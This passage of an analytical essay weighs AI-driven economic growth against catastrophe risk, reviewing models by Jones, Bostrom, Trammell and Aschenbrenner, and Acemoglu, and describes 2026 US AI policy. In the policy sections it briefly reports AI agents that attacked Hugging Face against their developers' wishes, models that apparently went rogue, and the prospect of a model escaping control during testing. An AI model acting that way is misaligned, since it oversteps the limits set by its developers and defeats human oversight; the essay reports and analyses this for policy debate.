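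The weak-links argument still allows for explosive growth. In most of the simulations, growth eventually becomes very fast once AI has taken over the last few tasks, so Jones and the optimists disagree mainly about when this will happen. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers there.

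Weak links could also limit AI's benefits more than its dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that an economy needs nearly all its links to improve before it grows much faster, but that someone can do great harm by breaking just one, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system.

### American growth in late 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that pace, which looks like a boom, the economy grows by about 1.1% in three months and 4.3% in a year.

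Growth had been slower in the preceding quarters. It was 2.2% in the second quarter and only 0.2% at the end of 2025, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, and each of the previous three quarters was below 3.4%, according to the economist James Hamilton in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Growth over the whole year was therefore at most about 2.5%, which is below average. Forecasters expected growth to slow to 2.9% in the fourth quarter, according to Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*.

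Much of the third quarter's strength came from building AI rather than using it. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that, in the first estimate, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4% and software spending at 9.6%. But American companies import many of the chips and computers. When a company installs a $30,000 Taiwanese chip in Virginia, statisticians add $30,000 to investment, then subtract the same amount for the import because the chip was made abroad.

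Using revised figures, Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors took away. His figures leave out the construction of data centres and power stations, where more of the money stays in the country. The building boom therefore did help growth, but by much less than the size of the investment suggests.

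The boom also takes workers and equipment from other businesses. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that firms in parts of the country cannot find builders. Computer prices, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. Baker thinks AI also explains much of the rise in consumer spending, because people with shares in AI companies feel richer. If so, a fall in those shares would hurt growth even if AI kept improving.

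Productivity is a better test of whether people are getting more done with AI. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A single quarter's figure is very noisy, though. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6% figure was published before GDP was revised upward, so the bureau will probably raise it, but a revision of that size to one quarter would change the 2.1% figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

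Growth of 2.1% is almost exactly the long-run average. It is higher than the US rate of about 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, and AI may be part of the reason. In late 2025, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used workers' own reports of time saved to estimate that generative AI could have raised American labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release in 2022. That would be more than the gain in TFP that Acemoglu expected over a decade. But workers may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on something other than work.

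Managers have noticed much less effect from AI. In February 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The share of firms using AI had risen from 61% to 71% in a year, yet more than 80% of the executives said productivity had not changed over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly half a percentage point a year. In a PwC survey of chief executives, 30% said AI had increased their revenue, while 22% said it had increased their costs.

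Company profits are a poor measure of the gains from using AI. BEA reports that they rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second. Those figures cover every industry, including firms that sell chips and computing power, and a chipmaker can make large profits from customers who have not yet made any money from the chips.

So far, the evidence is consistent with AI adding either a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth or almost nothing. It doesn't show the sharp acceleration that the most optimistic models predict, though in most of those models it comes later. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity much, because factory owners first had to reorganize their plants around it.

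### Which forecasts would be an industrial revolution

David Sacks has spoken of American growth of 4% to 5% a year. The Congressional Budget Office expects a little under 2% over the coming decade, partly because the workforce is growing slowly, so AI would have to add two to three points to reach Sacks's figure. The White House's economists collected estimates of how much AI could raise GDP. The highest, a 45% gain, would add 3.8 points a year if it happened within ten years, while the lowest would add 0.1.

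The table puts the forecasts on one scale, using an assumed baseline of 2% annual economic growth without AI. The comparison is rough because some forecasts are for TFP or income per person rather than total GDP.

| Forecast | Points added to annual growth | Years for output to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 0 | 35 |
| Acemoglu, for GDP | 0.1–0.2 | 32–34 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, to 2035 | about 0.15 | 33 |
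| Aghion and Bunel, from the task formula | 0.7 | 26 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | 0.8–1.3 | 21–25 |
| Sacks | 2–3 | 14–18 |
| Highest estimate the White House collected | 3.8 | 12 |
| Jones and Tonetti's faster version, in 2040 | nearly 8 | 8 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's explosive growth | 18 or more | under 4 |

Whether any of these forecasts amounts to an industrial revolution depends on whether the test is how much growth rises or how long the rise lasts. Aghion and Bunel forecast a clearly larger increase than Britain had in the Industrial Revolution, when its annual growth rose by about half a percentage point. But Britain's faster growth lasted, while they expect the boost from AI to fade unless AI also speeds up research. If it doesn't, AI would resemble the computer boom of the 1990s.

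That half-point also meant that British growth roughly quadrupled. To do the same for an economy growing by 2%, AI would have to raise growth to about 8%, a rate that appears only in the last two rows of the table. Trump's claim that AI will be *bigger* than the Industrial Revolution could therefore be true only if AI causes explosive growth or a smaller acceleration that continues for generations. Sacks's 4% to 5% would be less than a quadrupling. West Germany and Japan grew at least that fast for two decades after the Second World War, and people called it an economic miracle.

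The growth-first argument does not depend on the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year, so a 7% gain would add more than $2 trillion a year, and even a 1% gain would add more than $300 billion. Some benefits might not appear in GDP. If AI helped researchers prevent cancer or dementia, people might value the extra years of healthy life far more than the growth. On most economists' estimates, the gains from AI are large enough to be worth protecting, though they would take years or decades to arrive.

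## Weighing faster growth against a risk of catastrophe

The third premise of the growth-first argument is that the benefits lost by delaying AI would outweigh the harm the delay prevents. US officials assert this without calculating it. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who expects weak links to hold back growth from AI, tried to calculate it in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for much faster growth.

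### Ten per cent growth and a 1% chance of extinction

Jones considers a case in which AI raises growth to 10% a year, far more than most economists expect, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He chose the high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he calls his risk figures "completely made up".

Weighing faster growth against a risk of death requires putting a dollar value on life. US agencies that write safety rules value an American life at about $10 million. The figure means that people will pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Spread over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's annual consumption.

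So another year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of consumption, and a 1% chance of losing something worth 600% of consumption, which is an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so society should go ahead. In symbols, with *g* for growth, *δ* for the yearly risk and *v* for the value of a year of life in years of consumption, another year of AI is worthwhile if:

g > δ × v

If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% and AI is not worth starting. The break-even risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%.

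If AI is worth starting, society also has to decide when to stop. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. Society should stop when *v* reaches *g* ÷ *δ*, which is 10 in this example.

How long that takes depends on utility, the economists' measure of how much good a given level of consumption does a person. Extra money nearly always does less good the more a person already has. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and the best length of time to run AI is:

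T = 1/δ − v/g = 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 40 years

By then people would consume 55 times as much as today. The chance of extinction before then would be 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about one in three.

Economists use γ for how quickly the returns to consumption diminish. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1. If γ = 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much utility as the previous doubling, and the answer is very different.

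| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best time to run AI at a 1% yearly risk | 40 years | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Consumption afterwards, compared with today | 55 times | 1.57 times | 1.27 times |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Best time to run AI at a 2% yearly risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a scale where being dead is 0 and an average American life today is 6, consuming 55 times as much brings a person to 10 if γ is 1. A two-thirds chance of 10 is worth about 6.7, slightly better than a certain 6. If γ is 2, the same increase brings a person only to 6.98, and even infinite consumption would bring them only to 7. A two-thirds chance of 6.98 is worth less than 5, much worse than a certain 6.

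Jones does not claim to know the right value of γ, but he finds logarithmic utility unappealing because it implies that, if AI offered infinite consumption, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

Poorer people have more to gain from faster growth. With logarithmic utility, someone living on a tenth of the American average should accept a risk of up to 2.7% a year. This gives some support to Michael Kratsios's complaint that focusing on speculative risks is unfair to developing countries, although extinction would kill their people too.

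Under the same inequality, the break-even risk depends heavily on how much growth AI adds. If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, which is near the middle of economists' forecasts, the break-even risk falls from 1.7% a year to 0.17%. AI that adds so little growth might also be less dangerous.

### If AI also extends lives

Jones also considered a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 2% a year to 10%. With γ at 2, the highest risk worth taking is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more.

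The limit rises to 29% if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. In this model, each extra year of life does as much good as the one before, unlike extra money. Halving the death rate makes the future about a third more valuable, which by itself justifies a risk of up to about 25%, since a 75% chance of a future worth 4 equals a certain future worth 3. Faster growth adds the other four percentage points or so.

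The best argument for developing AI quickly is therefore medical. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, many people might die of diseases that faster development would have cured.

The 29% depends on debatable choices. Jones adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, and because he holds the birth rate fixed, longer lives also mean a larger population. Giving more weight to future years can therefore make the gamble look better. In the infinite-consumption case, it lowers the limit from 7% to 3% if AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

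Jones mentions two omissions that would favour caution. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse. He also leaves out safety research, which might lower the risk enough to make waiting worthwhile. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause for safety work, and his corrected calculations show that pausing is best in some cases.

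The risk in these models is also a fixed number, but the real risk depends partly on what companies and governments do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between developers and finds that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as technology. Amodei made the same objection to treating AI as a throw of the dice.

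### Counting the people who die during a delay

Nick Bostrom did much to start the modern worry about superintelligence, but he has also made a forceful case against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette walks away unharmed, but without superintelligence about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation.

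His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more. With *x* for the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching gives people more years on average if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97%. The limit is so high only because the gain is so large. If superintelligence added 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33%. If people cared 3% less about each successive year, as economists often assume, even a gain of 1,360 years would justify a risk of only about 44%.

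Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also worked out how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m₀* the yearly death rate now and *m₁* the death rate afterwards. The best wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Suppose research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The best wait is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years if it starts at 50%. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to roughly 19%. By then, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, and the deaths during that year would cancel out the benefit.

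These waits are probably too short. Bostrom sets the death rate at one in 40, or 2.5% a year, to match the 40 years people have left on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are decades from dying. With that rate in the same formula, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, that would take 11 years instead of eight months, or somewhat less because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

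Even on Bostrom's own figures, the best plan in many of his scenarios is to develop the AI system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before putting it to wide use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. Amodei rejected the pause suggested in 2023 for a similar reason.

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, which would shift the work to a more secretive and dangerous setting. Chips might keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance suddenly once the pause ended. People who pause too early and see no benefit might refuse to do it again when a pause matters.

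All this counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and anyone who thinks that matters should accept far less risk. Bostrom warns, in a note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that the best timeline also depends on important factors he did not cover. The caveat did not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent".

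The medical argument for speed also assumes that the cures require superintelligence. If specialised systems could find many of them, people could have much of the benefit without the most dangerous models. Bostrom accepts that a big medical advance from specialised systems could make it worthwhile to wait much longer for superintelligence.

### Whether faster progress is safer

Some economists doubt that growth and safety are in conflict. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, argue that faster technological progress can reduce the total chance of extinction.

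Their argument works best for what they call state risk, a danger that lasts as long as the world stays at a certain level of technology. Suppose that people can already engineer dangerous viruses but can't yet detect them quickly, creating a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If good detection is 50 years away, the total risk is about 5%. If faster progress brings it in 25 years, the risk is about 2.5%. Stopping all progress would be the worst choice, because the world would face the same danger every year until it eventually led to extinction.

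Wealth could also reduce the risk, because rich people lose little by giving up some consumption for safety and have more to live for. Risk might therefore rise at first and then fall as countries get richer, like some kinds of pollution. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

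The argument is much weaker for transition risk, which comes from creating something new. If each new AI model has a 1% chance of causing extinction, ten models carry a total risk of nearly 10%, whether companies release them over two years or twenty. In more complicated cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed can raise or lower the total. The danger that a new model escapes control looks more like transition risk, while the danger that criminals misuse existing models looks more like state risk.

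The result also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve no faster when the dangerous technology speeds up. Speeding it up can then turn a chance of survival into certain extinction. This is close to Amodei's fear that AI will outpace people's ability to control it.

Their paper appeals to opponents of regulation. *AI acceleration*, a post in the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, uses it to explain why faster may be safer. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their finding is "not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies". Much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from richer societies regulating more strictly, and a government that refuses to regulate as it gets richer would lose that benefit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still conclude in the abstract of a later version,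 *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), that the growth rate with the lowest total risk "may easily be high". The finding is a good reason to reject permanent stagnation, but it is much less relevant to a pause of a year or two in one technology.

### Why a more powerful technology can justify a slower start

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model, in which society gradually learns how dangerous a technology is, supports the opposite conclusion. The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), includes an example in which output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and faster with the new one. The new technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. If the disaster happens, half of the industries using the technology will be unable to give it up, and they will suffer yearly damage worth between one and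 five times their output.

The chance that a disaster is still to come falls with each year that passes without one, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. The last industry should adopt it after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

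Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the seemingly odd idea of waiting longer for a better technology. The damage grows with the technology's power, so being stuck with a more powerful one is worse. And when a technology keeps improving quickly, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so missing a few early years loses relatively little.

The example exaggerates the effect because its 3.8% growth rate is so close to the 4% rate at which Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future. At 3.8% growth, permanent damage counts for about seven times as much in today's money as it does at 2.6%. The result reverses if the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output.

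In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people suffer part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until there is more evidence that it is safe.

Adam Thierer would probably object to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast however widely they use the technology. If people learn mainly by trying things, as he argues, delaying the technology also delays the learning. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this possibility, but also that early use could make a disaster more likely. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, the economist Gans found that making companies liable for harm works better than restricting them beforehand in many scenarios. But he also found that the best policy depends on how large the harm could be compared with the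 benefits. Liability wouldn't work for extinction, because a company couldn't pay damages afterward.

### How much safety is worth paying for

Besides stopping AI or leaving it alone, governments can pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

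If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's GDP per person of about $85,000. Eliminating such a risk would be worth about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. This counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes, without any special concern for future generations.

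No amount of spending would eliminate the risk, so Jones modeled how much spending might reduce it. In his main example, the risk is 1% over ten years and safety work could remove at most half of it. He calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

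These shares look much too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 draft appears to count income in ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years, which makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the main example is zero, because Jones assumes that spending an entire year's GDP, about $30 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the total risk.

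His basic method still works for cheaper measures. It also shows that a real risk may not be worth spending money on if it is small enough and reducing it costs enough. Jones finds that the best amount to spend in his main example drops to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

### How the hoax claim supports the growth-first argument

The hoax claim and the growth-first argument are separate, but the first can supply a premise that the second needs. In its unqualified form, the growth-first argument is that no precaution against an AI catastrophe is worth the growth it would sacrifice. This follows if the warnings are a hoax because there is no danger. In Jones's inequality, *δ* is then zero, so any growth at all is enough to justify developing AI, and every rule meant to prevent a catastrophe is a waste.

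The case against regulation is just as strong if the people giving the warnings are honest but wrong. Only the danger itself affects the calculation, so accusing them of lying adds nothing to that case.

If *δ* is above zero, a rule is worth having when:

reduction in risk × value of what a catastrophe would destroy > cost of the rule

One hypothetical rule would require outside evaluators and extra security for the leading AI companies, at a cost of $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over ten years. Another would delay all of AI's economic gains by one year. If AI would otherwise add one percentage point to growth each year for ten years, the delay would leave output about 1% lower throughout that time, at a total cost of roughly $3 trillion. Extinction would kill about 340 million Americans, whose lives are worth $3,400 trillion at $10 million each.

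The delay has to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points to be worth its cost, and the evaluators by only 0.0003 points. The table shows what share of the total risk each rule would have to remove.

| Total chance of extinction from AI | Share the evaluators must remove | Share the one-year delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (median in Grace's survey of AI researchers) | 0.006% | 2% |
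| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 0.08% | 23% |
| 0.05% | 0.6% | more than all of it |
| Zero | never worth it | never worth it |

These calculations are crude because they leave out several things. Counting people in other countries and future generations would strengthen the case for both rules. Counting the medical benefits that a delay would postpone would weaken it. If AI could have saved 300,000 American lives during the lost year, about a tenth of the country's annual deaths, the cost of the delay would double. A rule might also fail to reduce the risk, or even increase it, for example by letting a less careful rival take the lead.

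The table still shows where the growth-first argument is strong. A person who agrees with the superforecasters can reasonably doubt that a year's delay would remove nearly a quarter of the danger. For someone who puts the risk at 0.05%, the delay would not be worth the lost growth even if it removed the risk entirely.

But the same people would have trouble rejecting the evaluators because of the growth they would prevent. Even if the chance of extinction were only one in 10,000, the evaluators would be worth their cost if they removed 3% of that risk, so opponents who object to the lost growth would have to believe that the risk is almost exactly zero. They could still argue that the evaluators would achieve nothing, or that they would help the leading companies capture their regulators.

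## What governments have done and how voters have responded

On 29 September 2026, fifteen days after calling the danger from AI a hoax, Donald Trump signed an accord in which six companies promised to have outside auditors check the safeguards on their most capable models. He said the same day that he would never stifle the technology. Since January 2025, his administration has scrapped federal rules and fought state ones, but it has also blocked AI models before anyone had proved that they did harm.

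Officials' actions can reveal their assumptions. A government that tests a model's hacking ability thinks the model might be able to hack. But a government can worry about cyberattacks and still dismiss the risk of human extinction, so it matters which danger each action addresses.

### Fewer rules, then a review of new models

Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, as Mondaq notes. Biden had signed it in October 2023. Its strictest provision required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold above any model then known, and to share their safety test results. It gave the government no power to stop a release. Trump said the order held back innovation. This is the growth-first argument, which doesn't depend on the claim that AI risk is a hoax.

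In December 2025 Trump issued an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Its goal was to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. A president cannot do that alone, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was to leave some state laws in place, including those that protect children.

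The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California and New York have meanwhile passed laws on frontier models. Trump complained that 50 sets of rules would cost too much, so the December order does not depend on any view about catastrophe. Someone who takes the danger seriously could agree that one federal law would be better, but would want Congress to pass it before the state laws disappeared.

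The administration changed course in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI produced much more powerful models. In May several companies agreed to share models with the government for national security purposes, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. On 2 June Trump signed an order on frontier models and cybersecurity. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review in four steps:

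1. Officials build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
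4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses first.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this review to create a compulsory licence. Trump also told agencies to strengthen their own networks and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

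The order makes sense only if AI-assisted hacking is a real danger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. But the order deals mainly with people who misuse AI, and hardly at all with AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. A review before release can also easily come too late for a model that escapes during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the month after the order ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

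### Who wanted the June order

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May but cancelled the event. He said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Newsday. Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

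Less than two weeks later, senior aides persuaded Trump that the government could not go on indefinitely without a framework, according to two officials cited in *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. They cut the review from 90 days to 30 and changed little else of substance. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* describes weeks of argument over how to get ahead of AI's disruption while regulating lightly. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they all describe some people close to the president taking the danger seriously enough to press him on it.

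On 4 August officials met AI companies to discuss the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the meeting followed a series of incidents in which AI models had apparently gone rogue. The White House planned to share the framework's details only with companies that might take part, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

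*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy about this. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, ARI, 2026). There are good reasons to keep the hacking test itself secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it, but the government could publish the procedure without the test. Secrecy about the procedure makes regulatory capture easier, because the largest companies help write rules that their smaller rivals cannot read.

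### Blocking models by export control

Before the voluntary review had started, the administration used export controls to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, says officials also pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners.

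Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said it amounted to an almost complete moratorium on new releases. He blamed officials for dismissing the risks, which had left them without experts or a plan when one arose. Khan is hardly neutral, and the ban on the Anthropic models lasted only a couple of weeks. But Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some leading AI companies, also asked for a formal process instead of one-off licences.

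This was a kind of precautionary regulation that Biden's order had not allowed. Three months later, Trump told the United Nations that law enforcement could keep AI in check.

War Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not loosen its safeguards on military use, according to the Washington Examiner. The administration then blocked the company's models for having too few restrictions. The two positions are compatible, since a safeguard against criminal hackers is different from a limit on what the army may do, but they gave other companies little idea of what the government wanted.

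### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
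2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator check it too;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

The first promise describes almost exactly what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face, and it also covers training, which the June review does not. The accord is therefore the hardest of the administration's acts to reconcile with the hoax claim. Trump signed a document that treats AI systems acting against their makers' intentions as a problem that companies must prevent, although the passages quoted don't mention extinction and he could say that he was only guarding against ordinary hacking.

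The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to take them. They also quote the signatories as accepting that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

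The promise of outside auditors is a weaker version of the first of Amodei's three steps, because the companies hire their own auditors and can decide how much to show them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous.

Opinion outside the government was divided. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that normally opposes regulation, published a cautious welcome to the accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but thought it left questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

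Courts may impose some liability without a new law. Duball reports that a class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking a state computer fraud law in the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. If the judge agrees, the argument for relying on existing law will be stronger, but only for harms that a company can pay for.

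### The task force and its deadlines

Trump said about ten people would oversee the voluntary safety pact he signed with AI CEOs, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) described the planned body as a board. The White House's AI task force, which officials call the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who coordinates the country's spy agencies.

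The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines with them (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to convene the board committee that reviews compliance.

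Dates make the promises easier to check. In January, anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. But Stan points out that the promises set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one in December, receive no report for two years and still meet every deadline. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, and low ones would be easy to meet.

At the same meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about encryption "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a claim about how serious the danger is now, and evidence can confirm or refute it.

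### The federal testing centre

The government's experts on frontier models work at a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following Trump's instruction to agencies to use the term "super intelligence".

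The centre tests new models, and it would have no reason to do so if they were harmless. But it has little money for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain gives its equivalent. The four largest American AI companies planned to spend about 70,000 times the centre's budget on infrastructure in 2026.

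The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that three senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

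Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen. The lack of published test results is the more worrying sign, because without them outsiders can't tell whether the White House is changing the findings.

The White House also says that Trump has commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science council. This seems inconsistent with the view that AI risk is a hoax, though a president who expected the report to find nothing might still want one. Sacks, who has called the alarm a psychological operation, co-chairs the council.

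### Bills before Congress

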